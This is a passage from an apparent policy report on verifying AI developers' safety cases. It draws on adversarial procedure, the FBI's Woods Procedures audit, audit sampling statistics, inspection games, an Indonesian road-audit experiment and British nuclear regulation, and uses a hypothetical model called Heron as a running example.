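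Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared two advocates with an official who investigates alone. He found the advocates' procedure strictly better even when the official is, on average, as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof. When neither side has conclusive evidence, the arbitrator can rule against the side that should have been able to produce some. An official whose investigation turns up nothing cannot draw that inference. A safety case already puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model, the staff and the logs.

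Other models are less favourable to advocates. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) describes a court in which each side submits its most favourable evidence and the court uses the difference between them, while an inquisitor uses the average of everything he finds. Neither system is always better. Partisans also withhold evidence. For example, a critic of Heron might run several tests and mention only the one that went badly.

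If both sides can search equally hard for evidence, their biases may roughly cancel, but a developer will normally have far more resources than its critics. Suppose test results scatter around the truth in a bell curve, and the developer picks the best of 100 results while the critic picks the worst of 5. On average, the developer's result will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high and the critic's about 1.2 too low. A reviewer who averaged the two would be too optimistic by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. An earlier version of Shin's paper, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), reports increasing returns to a party's information, which suggests that a critic adds little with limited access to the model but a great deal with good access.

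Adding an advocate can even leave the reviewer worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that this can happen when disclosing evidence is burdensome, because each side may disclose less if it expects the other to inform the reviewer anyway. When concealing evidence is burdensome instead, an extra party tends to make the others more forthcoming. A regulator that wants useful opponents should therefore make it easy to submit evidence and penalize parties that hide it.

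Opponents also take time and have to be paid, though patent offices and surveillance courts sometimes use them anyway. A critic who needed two months to test Heron properly would delay it by two months even if it were safe, and developers replace their models often enough for that delay to matter.

### Which facts about an AI model can a reviewer verify?

A reviewer can easily verify Heron's score from the original log or by running the problems again. The developer's claim that it chose the limit of 15 before testing is harder to verify, because an internal document with an early date proves little. The reviewer could verify it easily if the developer had filed the limit with someone else beforehand.

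The claim that the testing drew out Heron's best performance is of a different kind, because it implies that no other method would get a higher score. A reviewer can refute it by finding such a method, but trying and failing to find one only makes the claim more plausible. The developer's statement that it has reported all its relevant tests has the same problem.

Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve registration, hospitals, funding bodies and hundreds of patients. A developer can put 50 questions to a model in an afternoon without anyone outside the company knowing. Carpenter and Ezell worried in 2024 that a regulator might see a lab but not all of its tests, or see the original model but not a modified one, and that developers might not document some internal tests at all. The European Commission can demand documents, which deals with part of this problem, but it cannot obtain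 records of tests that developers never documented.

For familiar hazards, a reviewer probably knows which tests a competent developer would have run. A specialist in biological weapons who read that Heron had failed the laboratory problems would ask whether anyone had tried it with human novices, and would be suspicious if the developer avoided the question. Government testers who see models from several companies can also compare the tests each company has run.

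The reviewer has much less information about less familiar hazards. Drug regulators have decades of data on liver damage and know to ask about it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can list the ways in which advanced AI might go wrong, let alone attach probabilities to them. They compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. If neither the developer nor the reviewer has thought of a hazard, the reviewer cannot tell from the lack of a test for it whether the developer is hiding something.

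AI developers could register tests in advance, as drug companies do, but they would first have to settle what counts as a test. A clinical trial has a clear beginning and end, whereas developers try out unfinished models all the time, and a duty to register every trial run might discourage them from experimenting. They could register only the tests they intend to rely on in the safety case, fix the model version and the scoring in advance, and report every run from then on. A developer could still try ten versions of the test privately before registering one. But if the registered run used fresh questions that someone else had chosen, an unsafe model would again have only a one-in-five chance of passing it.

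## What did audits of secret surveillance applications find?

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a US court that decides in secret whether the government may wiretap or search people it suspects of working for a foreign power. Only the government appears before it. In 2020, auditors compared 29 of the FBI's applications with the files meant to support them and found fault with all 29. The Justice Department then concluded that none of the errors had undermined the court's decisions. A regulator who checked an AI developer's safety case against its records might well face the same awkward combination of widespread errors and a finding that none of them undermined the decision.

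### The court and the Woods Procedures

Congress created the court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Its members are ordinary federal judges. They rotate in from their home districts, generally for a week at a time, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *FISA Reauthorization* (2023). For each application, an FBI agent describes the evidence, a lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division drafts the application, and the Attorney General or another senior official approves it. The judge can ask questions but relies on the government's declaration that the facts are right. If she finds probable cause to believe that a US person is an agent of a foreign power, she can authorise up to 90 days of surveillance, which the FBI can apply to renew.

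Someone whose house the police search can later challenge the statement the officer made to get the warrant, as Jerome Franks did, but the target of a FISA order generally never gets that chance. Other outsiders have not been able to check the applications either, because the government has tightly restricted access to them, as Just Security's *Reforming the FISA Process* notes.

The main safeguard is therefore one that the FBI applies to itself. In November 2000 the court complained of errors in 75 counterterrorism applications, and the following April the FBI adopted the Woods Procedures. The agent must compile a "Woods File" with a document supporting every factual statement in the application. If a statement rests on an informant, a handler must confirm what the application says about the informant's reliability. The agent and a supervisor both sign a form confirming that they have checked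 each statement against the file. For a renewal, the agent must check the old statements again as well as the new ones. The FBI's policy is that applications should be "scrupulously accurate".

### The Carter Page applications

In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four successive surveillance orders against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Horowitz (2023), the Justice Department's inspector general, told Congress in *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz* that he had found seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application and 17 by the time of the last. The FBI made these mistakes even though it knew the Page applications would get more scrutiny than most.

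The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*, a history of the court's response, lists the seven faults in the first application. Five were omissions. For example, the FBI left out that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency for five years and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. It also left out his statement to an informant that he had "literally never met" Paul Manafort, although one of the reports behind the application, which came from Christopher Steele, described Page as Manafort's go-between with Russia. The other two faults were misstatements, one of which overstated how far others had corroborated Steele's earlier work.

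The Justice Department's lawyers had not known about these problems. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Misc. 19-02 Order* (2019) responded to reports that FBI staff had given the lawyers false information and withheld facts that hurt the FBI's case. The department later accepted that at least two of the four applications had not established probable cause.

### How the auditors chose and checked 29 applications

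Horowitz published his report on Page in December 2019 and immediately began a wider audit to find out whether the case was an anomaly. The FBI had made 3,399 applications concerning US persons in the five years to September 2019. The auditors visited eight field offices of varying sizes and chose 29 of the more than 700 applications those offices had submitted.

The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgement, not at random. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) explains that they wanted to see different parts of the work, with roughly the right mix of terrorism and espionage cases, and that the results cannot be projected to the other applications. If they had drawn the 29 at random, finding faults in every one would have implied that the great majority of the rest had faults too. They had meant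 to look at more applications and offices, but the pandemic stopped them.

The auditors took each factual statement in an application, looked for the supporting document in the Woods File, and noted any statement that the file contradicted, did not clearly support, or did not cover. They raised these problems with the agents when they could. They did not search the FBI's other records for support, look systematically for facts the applications had left out, or judge whether any error mattered.

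*Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported the first results that March. The FBI could not find the original Woods File for four of the 29 applications, and for three of those it did not know whether one had ever existed. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25, which averaged about 20 problems each and ranged from fewer than five to about 65. Some agents said they had checked only the new statements when renewing an order, contrary to FBI policy.

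### What the government told the court

The court ordered the government to say how many of these problems were material, meaning capable of influencing a judge's decision on probable cause. FBI lawyers rechecked all 29 applications, this time searching other FBI records as well as the Woods Files. The Justice Department then notified the court of 209 errors, including false statements, unsupported statements and some omissions. The auditors had raised the points behind 162 of them, and the FBI lawyers found the other 47. The auditors had therefore missed some errors, though in four cases they had no files to work from.

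The department judged four of the 209 errors material. In one application, for instance, the FBI reported that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but omitted evidence that he had said so to provoke the police. In another, the FBI wrote that the target supported a particular group when the file showed support only for a cause.

The other 205 errors included 38 typing errors, 42 wrong dates, 17 statements that nobody could find support for, and 15 facts attributed to the wrong source. The remaining 93 were other departures from the source documents that the department considered immaterial. For example, according to one application, a target had returned from the country whose spying worried the FBI, but according to the file, he had returned from a different continent.

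The auditors counted another 209 statements (coincidentally the same number) for which the Woods File lacked adequate documents but the FBI later found support elsewhere.

| Fault | Applications affected, out of 29 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Woods File missing, or not supporting every statement | 29 | Inspector general |
| At least one error reported to the court | 27 | Justice Department |
| At least one material error | 3 | Justice Department |
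| An error that undermined probable cause | 0 | Justice Department |

The FBI also inventoried the Woods Files for its more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reviewed the paperwork and found that at least 183 files, or about 2.6%, were missing, destroyed or incomplete. In the sample of 29, the FBI could not find 14% of the original files. The two figures cover different sets of applications, and the inventory figure is a minimum. Still, the gap shows why projecting from a sample picked by judgement is risky.

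In November 2020, while answering an inquiry into its candour, the government told the court that the FBI had "accounted for" every one of these files. An FBI official explained to the auditors that a file counted as accounted for if a field office found it incomplete but put together a new one before the deadline. The government's statement was accurate, but the government did not tell the court the most important number, which was how many files the FBI had needed to rebuild.

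### Did the errors matter?

One reading of the audit is that the procedure failed nearly everywhere. Judge James Boasberg, who by then presided over the court, wrote that none of the 29 applications had a Woods File that supported every fact, and thought this cast doubt on other applications too. The FBI had set the standard itself and had almost twenty years to meet it. Supervisors had signed to confirm that they had reviewed the files, but the auditors generally found no other evidence of the reviews.

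The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supplemental Response to the Court's Order Dated April 3, 2020* (2020) reported one material omission and 63 lesser errors in the first 14 applications. It said that the FBI had resolved many of the auditors' concerns by finding the right document elsewhere. The FBI put the number of factual statements in those applications at about 2,651, so only about 2.4% were wrong or unsupported. One field office complained that the auditors' approach would divert agents from the facts that matter to making "picture perfect Woods binders".

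Much of the disagreement comes from whether people count faulty statements or flawed applications. An application in that first batch contained about 190 factual statements on average. If 2.4% of them are faulty, a typical application has four or five faults, and almost every application has at least one. An FBI official who said that nearly every statement was sound could therefore be right, and so could an auditor who said that nearly every application was flawed. The other 15 applications were worse, with 139 known errors by the end of July, or about nine each.

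Since supporting documents were found later, many of the statements were probably true, which is what matters most to the target. But the file is meant to make an agent look at the document before he vouches for the statement, and a document found years later does not show that he did.

The weakest part of the department's case is that it judged materiality itself. The inspector general offered no opinion on materiality, so the reassuring figures come from the department's own lawyers. The lawyers were stricter than FBI field staff, and in 30 instances they reported something to the court that field staff had said was not an error. One field office dismissed a missing fact as "subjective", but the lawyers classed it as a material omission. Officials announced in July and August 2020 that the review had uncovered only two material errors, and in October they notified the court of two more.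 Nobody independent has published a judgement on materiality, so we don't know whether an outsider would have found more material errors or agreed with the lawyers.

The FBI and the department had also received earlier warnings from their own routine accuracy reviews. Horowitz looked at 34 reports from these reviews, covering 42 applications. The reviewers had found about 390 problems in 39 of the applications and had classed none as material. Staff at FBI headquarters used the FBI's own reports mainly to confirm that each office had done its reviews, and had not analysed them for recurring problems.

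### Why checking the file misses omissions

The Woods Procedures test whether the statements in an application have support. An agent could have a perfect Woods File for an application that contained only true, documented statements but left out all the evidence that weakened the case for surveillance. Most of the problems in the first Page application were omissions of this kind, so a flawless Woods File would not have prevented them.

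A file check can catch an omission if the supporting document contains the missing fact and the checker reads the whole document. That seems to be how the reviewers learned that one target had been trying to provoke the police. But Page's denials came from separate conversations, and his relationship with the other agency appeared in that agency's information. A checker who started from the application would have had no reason to look for either.

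The National Security Division now does two kinds of review. In an accuracy review, its lawyers check that the most authoritative document supports each factual statement. They do this every year for at least one application from each of 25 to 30 field offices. They used to tell the office in advance which application they would examine and let agents gather missing documents during the review. This was a reasonable way to find out whether a statement was true, but it made the files look better than they had been. After the audit, the division planned to stop giving notice, and its lawyers began recording what was missing from the file.

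In May 2020 the division introduced completeness reviews, in which lawyers look for material information that an application should have included but did not. Of these checks, only the completeness review is aimed directly at the main problem in the Page case. It takes much longer because the reviewer has to look beyond the documents the agent selected. In the six months to February 2021, the division did eight completeness reviews covering 42 applications and nine accuracy reviews covering 30. Officials told the auditors that the new reviews had already proved useful, but the lawyers who do them work for the same division that presents the applications to the court.

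### Reforms, and whether they worked

The court asked for changes before the results of the wider audit came out. It appointed an outside adviser, who thought the FBI's first proposals were insufficient. In March 2020 Boasberg barred FBI staff facing disciplinary proceedings from working on applications and required new attestations of accuracy. After the inspector general's memorandum, he ordered regular progress reports and the review of the 29 applications.

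The FBI made more than 40 changes. Agents must now keep Woods Files electronically, with a separate file for each application, and number the factual statements that need support. Supervisors must check every statement, and both they and the agents must affirm that they have told the department's lawyers about anything that might cast doubt on the case. A field agent who knows the investigation now swears to the application. Previously, a headquarters official usually did so, relying on the field office's assurances. Headquarters, rather than the FBI's local lawyers, now chooses which applications those lawyers review. A new Office of Internal Auditing checks compliance.

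These are sensible changes, but there is little public evidence of how well they have worked. By April 2023, Horowitz had closed all but one of the 12 recommendations from the wider audit. The remaining one, on supervisors' reviews, stayed open because the FBI still could not show that those reviews involved more than a signature. He had also kept open part of a recommendation from the Page report, on getting all relevant information to the department's lawyers. The FBI had written new procedures and trained its staff, but it had done the same in 2001, and he wanted data from later compliance reviews before accepting that the new procedures worked.

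Later figures are much better, but they measure how often FBI staff followed the rules when searching communications collected under Section 702 of the Act. That section covers foreigners' communications, which the government collects without an individual order for each target. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate* covers reviews from 2023, and HSToday carried the FBI's announcement of a 96% rate in an earlier internal audit. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) also examines these searches. No published audit up to December 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of applications with Woods Files, so outsiders cannot tell whether the error rate has fallen.

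### What carries over to a safety case

An AI developer could easily keep something like a Woods File. It would number the factual statements in its safety case, attach the record that supports each one, and lock the file before submitting the case. An unannounced auditor could then see which records the developer's staff had when they submitted it. If Heron's developer could gather documents after learning which claims the auditor had picked, it might produce genuine notes showing that specialists had spent weeks eliciting answers from the model. The auditor would learn that the claim was true, but not whether anyone had checked it before the developer relied on it.

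The dispute over materiality would also arise with AI, but the developer and the regulator could settle some of it early by agreeing which claims in the safety case are critical before the audit begins. They would then decide how much a claim matters before learning whether it is false.

Errors are likely to do more damage in a safety case than in a surveillance application. Probable cause usually rests on several facts, so the department's lawyers could set aside an incorrect one and ask whether the rest were enough. But if Heron's test score is wrong, nothing else in the safety case supports the conclusion. Whether a 2.4% error rate would undermine a safety case therefore depends on which facts are wrong. There is also no reason to expect AI developers to make mistakes at the same rate as the FBI. Their rate could be higher or lower.

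The Woods Procedures would also cover only part of a safety case, because the FBI requires documents for factual assertions but not for assessments, summaries or conclusions. A similar file for Heron would therefore not expose the bad inference in its safety case.

Checking whether a safety case is complete would be harder at an AI company than checking an FBI surveillance application. The inspector general works inside the Justice Department and could read the FBI's files, and the FBI records much of what its agents do. AI developers may not document all their informal tests, and few of the officials who review their models can demand the records that do exist.

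However, outsiders can ask Heron their own questions once it is on sale, and may find that it helps novices more than the developer claimed. People under secret surveillance usually can't correct what the FBI told the court about them.

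## How likely is a sampled audit to find an error?

If one statement in 20 is wrong, an auditor who checks 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only one statement in 400 is wrong, the same 59 checks have about a 15% chance of finding it. Sampling is good at finding common errors, but a single false statement can be enough to invalidate a safety case.

### The basic calculation

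Suppose a proportion p of the statements in a very large set are faulty, and an auditor picks n of them at random. Each one is sound with probability 1 − p, so all n are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) derives the same formula in *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020). Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the sample size for 95% detection, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

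| Share of statements that are faulty | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that a sample of 40 finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99% |
| 5% | 59 | 87% |
| 1% | 299 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4% |

A rule of thumb from Rivest's *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (2006), written with elections in mind, gives nearly the same answers. Rivest suggests a sample large enough that you would expect to see three faulty items, or about 3/p for an error rate of p. The formula doesn't include the size of the whole set. If 1% of statements are wrong, a sample of 299 is about as likely to find an error among ten million statements as among a hundred thousand.

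In a small set the auditor does somewhat better, because each sound statement she rules out leaves fewer places for the faulty ones to be. If b of N statements are faulty, the detection probability is

1 − C(N − b, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways of choosing n items from N. With 400 statements of which 4 are faulty, she needs to check 211 instead of 299. That is a real saving, but it is still more than half the document.

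### Auditors who miss errors

So far we have assumed that the auditor recognises every error she looks at, but real auditors miss some. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditing US listed companies, warns in *AS 2315*, its standard on sampling, that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a misstatement.

If she recognises each error with probability d, p in the formula becomes pd. With 10% of statements faulty and d equal to one half, the effective error rate is 5%, and the sample she needs grows from 29 to 59. The surveillance auditors had raised 162 of the 209 errors that the Justice Department eventually reported, or 78%. This is only a rough guide to d, because the auditors had no files for some applications and both they and the department may have missed other errors. If d were 78%, she would need a sample of 38.

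Enlarging the sample helps only if the auditor's misses are roughly random. An auditor who compares numbers with a log will nearly always spot a wrong test score, but she may never notice that the testers gave the model poor instructions, because she doesn't know what good ones look like. For that kind of error, d is close to zero, and she could read every record without finding it. A second auditor with different expertise would help more than checking another hundred statements.

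### Finding an error and measuring how common errors are

An auditor who only wants to know whether there are any errors can stop at the first one. Discovery sampling works roughly this way. As *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* describes it, auditors expect everything to comply at the start, and a single defect often triggers further action.

Measuring the error rate takes more data than detecting an error. If an auditor checks 29 random statements and finds one error, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.1% to 18%. If she finds none, the rate could still be as high as 10%. A clean sample of 29 is therefore decent evidence that errors aren't widespread, but it only very weakly supports the claim that there are none.

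Extreme results are more informative. Suppose 29 randomly chosen files all fail. If the true failure rate were 80%, this would happen about once in 650 attempts. If it were about 90%, this would happen 5% of the time (p²⁹ = 0.05), which makes 90% the approximate one-sided 95% lower bound. An auditor could then say with some confidence that at least nine files in ten were faulty.

The surveillance auditors found faults in all 29 applications they examined, but they could not claim this bound because it requires a random sample, and they had picked the applications by judgement. Someone looking for the worst files among 700 could find 29 bad ones even if the other 671 were perfect, a failure rate of 4%. The PCAOB accordingly says in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, that results from items an auditor selects for being important or risky "cannot be projected to the entire population".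 The surveillance auditors wanted a varied selection rather than the worst cases, which makes 4% hard to believe, but there is no formula for how much weight to give their intentions.

Choosing by risk is still often the better way to find errors. It just can't tell the auditor how common they are elsewhere.

### One false statement among 400

Heron's full-length safety case contains 400 factual statements. Suppose exactly one is false, and that error invalidates the conclusion. An auditor who checks 40 statements at random has a 10% chance (40 in 400) of including the false one. She would have to check 380 to raise that chance to 95%.

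Election auditors have an easier job than auditors of safety cases because stealing an election takes many false counts, while a developer may need only one false statement. Rivest considers a county with 400 precincts where the winner led by 1%. He assumes that a cheat wouldn't risk changing more than 20% of the votes in any precinct, and so would have to corrupt at least 10 precincts to change the result. Auditors who recount 103 precincts have a 95% chance of catching at least one corrupted precinct.

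Financial auditors usually benefit in a similar way, since they care about totals. In an example from the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000, and projects an overstatement of $60,000 across the whole account. She then compares that with the largest error she could tolerate. Statements in a safety case don't add up like this, so finding that only 0.25% of them are false wouldn't show that the case is sound.

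Under the same standard, the auditor examines every item that could do serious damage on its own and samples the rest. Suppose Heron's safety case has 20 critical claims. She checks all 20 and uses her other 20 checks on a random sample of the remaining 380.

| Plan | Chance of finding the fatal statement if it is on the critical list | Chance if nobody recognised it as critical |
|---|---|---|
| 40 at random from 400 | 10% | 10% |
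| All 20 critical claims, plus 20 at random from the other 380 | 100% | 5% |
| 380 at random from 400 | 95% | 95% |

These figures assume that she recognises the error when she sees it. If she would do so only half the time, halve them all.

The targeted plan is better overall as long as its list has more than a 5% chance of including the fatal statement, which is the chance that a list of 20 statements picked at random would have. If the list has an 80% chance, the targeted plan finds the error 81% of the time.

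But a statement can look trivial and still overturn the conclusion if it is false. Heron's developer might state in an appendix that the version it tested is the version it sells. An engineer listing the critical claims could easily skip this, but if it is false, the score of 6 out of 50 belongs to a different model. An auditor should therefore work through the argument herself, asking whether the conclusion would survive without each statement, rather than accept the developer's list. The 20 random checks also modestly test the list, because finding an error there that overturns the conclusion would show that the list was incomplete. If all 20 statements are correct, about 50 of the other 380 could still be faulty.

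She can also sample the records behind a single claim. The score is based on 50 marked answers. If the developer had altered 10 marks to lower the score from 16 to 6, re-marking 12 answers would give her a 95% chance of catching at least one alteration. A more careful developer would alter only two, lowering the score to 14, just under the limit of 15. She would then have to re-mark 39 answers for the same chance. Since there are only 50, she might as well re-mark them all.

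None of this helps find omissions, such as the volunteer trial, because they are not among the 400 statements. Financial auditors have the same problem with unrecorded debts. The PCAOB advises them to sample from a source that would contain the missing items. To look for unrecorded purchases, for example, they start from later cash payments and check whether each one matches something in the accounts. At an AI company, an auditor could start from records of computer use, or of payments to trial participants, and check whether the safety case mentions each piece of work.

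### What does it take to deter a lie?

Audits can also prevent misstatements that they would have been unlikely to find. Suppose a developer gains G from a false statement if nobody catches it. If auditors do catch it, the developer loses that gain and pays a fine F. With detection probability q, lying brings in (1 − q)G − qF on average. A developer that cares only about money has no reason to lie if this is zero or less, which means

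q ≥ G / (G + F).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for a state that is tempted to break an arms-control treaty.

Suppose a false test score would let Heron's developer start selling three months early, which is worth $500 million. If the fine is $1 million, the detection probability has to be at least 500/501, or 99.8%, to deter this, and no sampled audit will achieve that. If the fine is $5 billion, a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, is enough. A random check of 40 statements has a 10% chance of finding a single falsehood, so it would be just enough.

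The formula may make deterrence look easier than it is, because it assumes that a developer caught lying forfeits what it gained. A developer that has sold access for three months may keep the revenue. Deterrence then requires q to be at least G/F, so a fine smaller than the gain can't deter anyone, even if detection is certain.

F includes the statutory fine and any other losses a developer might suffer if caught lying, such as losing customers or staff, or having to withdraw the model. q is the chance that an audit takes place, the auditor looks at the false statement and recognises it, and a penalty follows. If she checks every critical claim but recognises only half of the errors in them, F has to be at least as large as the gain. If she also audits only one submission in five, F has to be at least nine times the gain.

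In theory, very large fines are the cheap solution. But I doubt regulators could rely on them alone, because a government might well hesitate to impose a fine that would ruin one of its country's leading AI companies, and developers would know that. Fines also do less about honest mistakes. They give a developer a reason to check its own work, but someone who doesn't know a number is wrong can't weigh the gain against the penalty.

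### Why audits should be hard to predict

Checking takes resources, so regulators need to know how little of it is enough. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies contracts in which only one party knows how well a project has turned out, and the other must use resources to find out. Under fixed rules, a check takes place when the informed party reports a bad result, which would reduce what it has to pay. Insurers similarly investigate claims but not years without one. An AI developer benefits from reporting good results instead. It has little reason to falsely admit that its model is dangerous, so auditors should concentrate on the claims that help it get to market.

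Townsend then showed that random checks can be better than fixed ones. If every suspicious report is checked, a liar does much worse than an honest party, so checks can be less frequent without making lying worthwhile. Suppose a check costs $400,000 and a one in four chance of being checked is enough to keep the developer honest. Random checks then cost an average of $100,000 per submission, with the same effect on behaviour. Townsend's model assumes that a check always reveals the truth, so real regulators would have to check more often.

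Game theorists call problems of this kind inspection games, and have studied them since the arms-control debates of the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys uses from disarmament to accounting and pollution. The inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it has done. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) contrasts this with quality control in a factory, where no one is trying to deceive the inspector. A factory inspector could check every tenth item on the line without much harm, but if an auditor always checked every tenth statement of a safety case, the developer would soon make sure those statements had no errors.

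Avenhaus illustrates the logic with ticket inspection. If inspectors check everyone, everyone pays and the inspections seem like a waste of money, but if they stop checking, people stop paying. The inspectors therefore check at random, often enough that dodging the fare saves nothing on average. The required rate is the fare divided by the fine, so with a fare of €3 and a fine of €60 they would check one passenger in 20.

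In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines from ticket inspections covered only about half of the inspectors' cost. Avenhaus found that Munich was checking passengers at about the right rate, and suggested that the fines fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them. The people most likely to cheat were therefore checked less often than the average passenger. Something similar would happen if a developer learned in advance which claims an auditor had picked.

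A regulator can publish how many statements it will check while keeping secret which ones. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) found that an inspector gains by publicly committing to a random schedule. The inspected party then obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain, whereas without the commitment it would sometimes risk breaking them. A regulator should therefore be willing to announce that it will trace 40 statements in every safety case, provided it picks them only after the developer has submitted the final version.

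The timing of audits also matters. Suppose a regulator can do only one audit in 12 months, the developer can see when it happens, and the penalty for a violation is as large as the reward. By von Stengel's formula, the regulator should audit in the first month with probability 1/13. If it hasn't yet audited, the probability rises to 1/12 in the second month, and so on up to 1/3 in the eleventh and certainty in the twelfth. Each of the first 11 months then has the same overall chance of an audit, and the last has twice that chance. After the audit, however, the developer knows it is safe for the rest of the year. AI regulators can avoid this problem by auditing old safety cases, provided the developer has to keep the records. Von Stengel's inspector can't do this, because he can catch a violation only while it is happening.

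### An experiment with village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether the threat of an audit changes behaviour. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money, at an average cost of about $8,900. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 of them, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

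Olken needed a measure of theft that didn't depend on the auditors. After the villagers had finished the roads, his engineers dug samples from each one to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and wages, and built four short test roads to see how much material goes missing when nobody steals any. Then they compared their estimate of each road's cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

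In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The estimated effect varied with the method, from about 5 percentage points (which could have been chance) to about 9, and Olken settled on 8. Villages that got an early audit as well as a final one did no better than those that expected only a final one, so the threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction.

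More surprisingly, a lot of spending was still missing even when an audit was certain. If an audit always led to a penalty, nobody should have stolen anything. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts, and rarely proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. In the formula, q was well below one even though every village got an audit, and F was often small.

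Officials also gave more of the road jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check. Olken notes that this could have innocent reasons, but it may have been a substitute for stealing. An AI developer that expected auditors to trace its statements to records might likewise improve its records and become more selective about which tests it mentioned.

The experiment compares an announced, certain audit with a small random chance of one, so it doesn't show whether surprise audits work better. Village road-building is also very different from AI development. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

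### Few developers and few releases

Ticket inspectors see huge numbers of passengers, and the FBI made thousands of surveillance applications in five years. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each releases a few major ones a year. Suppose a regulator receives 20 safety cases a year and two of them are seriously faulty. It would have to audit 16 to have at least a 95% chance of picking one or both of the faulty cases, so it might as well audit all 20.

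Small numbers also make it hard to estimate an error rate that will be useful next year. Developers change their models, tests and staff between releases, so last year's safety cases may be a poor guide to this year's. And while a transport company can tolerate missing some fare dodgers, finding one of two faulty safety cases isn't good enough if the other is for a model that can help someone make a virus.

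Random selection among submissions could still deter lying, because each submission would have a one in five chance of being audited, however few developers there are. But four out of five submissions would get no check for honest mistakes. With 20 submissions a year, a regulator can review all of them and audit a sample of each one's contents. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they examine what they call a "deep thin slice" of a safety case.

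A single submission offers plenty to sample, since a developer may have 100,000 transcripts of its tests. An auditor who reads 299 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 1% of the total. Five random samples, the minimum for each evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice, have only a 41% chance of revealing a problem that affects 10% of the transcripts. That chance reaches 95% only when the problem affects about 45% of them.

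An auditor could also have a language model read all hundred thousand transcripts. The PCAOB lists effective automation as one of the situations in which auditors might examine every item instead of a sample. Reading every transcript would remove the risk that the sample leaves out the ones with problems, but the language model might miss the same kind of problem every time. People could estimate how much it misses by reading a random sample of the transcripts it had passed.

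## How are safety cases checked in nuclear power and military aviation?

British nuclear inspectors read only part of most safety cases, and they choose that part by judgement. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) advises inspectors at ONR, the nuclear regulator, that three or four samples are enough for most inspections. If the samples were random, they would be of little use, since four checks have a 95% chance of catching a fault only if it affects more than half of the items. But the inspectors are mainly looking for bad habits in the organisation that wrote the safety case, and these tend to show up in more than one place.

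### The operator checks first

ONR's *LC 14*, a guide to the licence condition on safety documents, describes the review an operator should complete before ONR examines a safety case. For the more serious cases, people who neither wrote the safety case nor run the plant assess it independently, and the operator's Nuclear Safety Committee then considers the result. The amount of review depends on how much harm could follow if the operator had planned or done the work badly, not on the operator's own estimate of the risk. This makes sense because the estimate is one of the things under review.

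ONR bases its final assessment on the version of the safety case that the operator has approved, so a serious fault in that version is also evidence that the operator's own checks failed. ONR's *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), an earlier version of the guide, told inspectors to look for pressures that can weaken several checks at once, such as tight deadlines, staff shortages and incentive schemes.

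The operator is also supposed to use the safety case to run the plant. ONR, the nuclear regulator, complains in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that some safety cases exist mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. If maintenance staff work from the document, they may notice when it's wrong. An AI developer that wrote a safety case only for a regulator would lose that check.

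### Expectations before reading

Dallas warns inspectors against reading passively. Before reading much of the submission, an inspector should work out what a good one would contain, using the law, accepted practice and her own knowledge of the subject. She records a plan for the assessment and compares the operator's work with her expectations. She repeats these steps as she learns more.

Listing the hazards before reading the document helps a reviewer find omissions, which Dallas thinks are often the most serious faults. A reviewer who starts with the document tends to check whether each statement in it is right, and nothing prompts her to think about a hazard the writers left out. If she has already listed the hazards herself, she will notice the gap.

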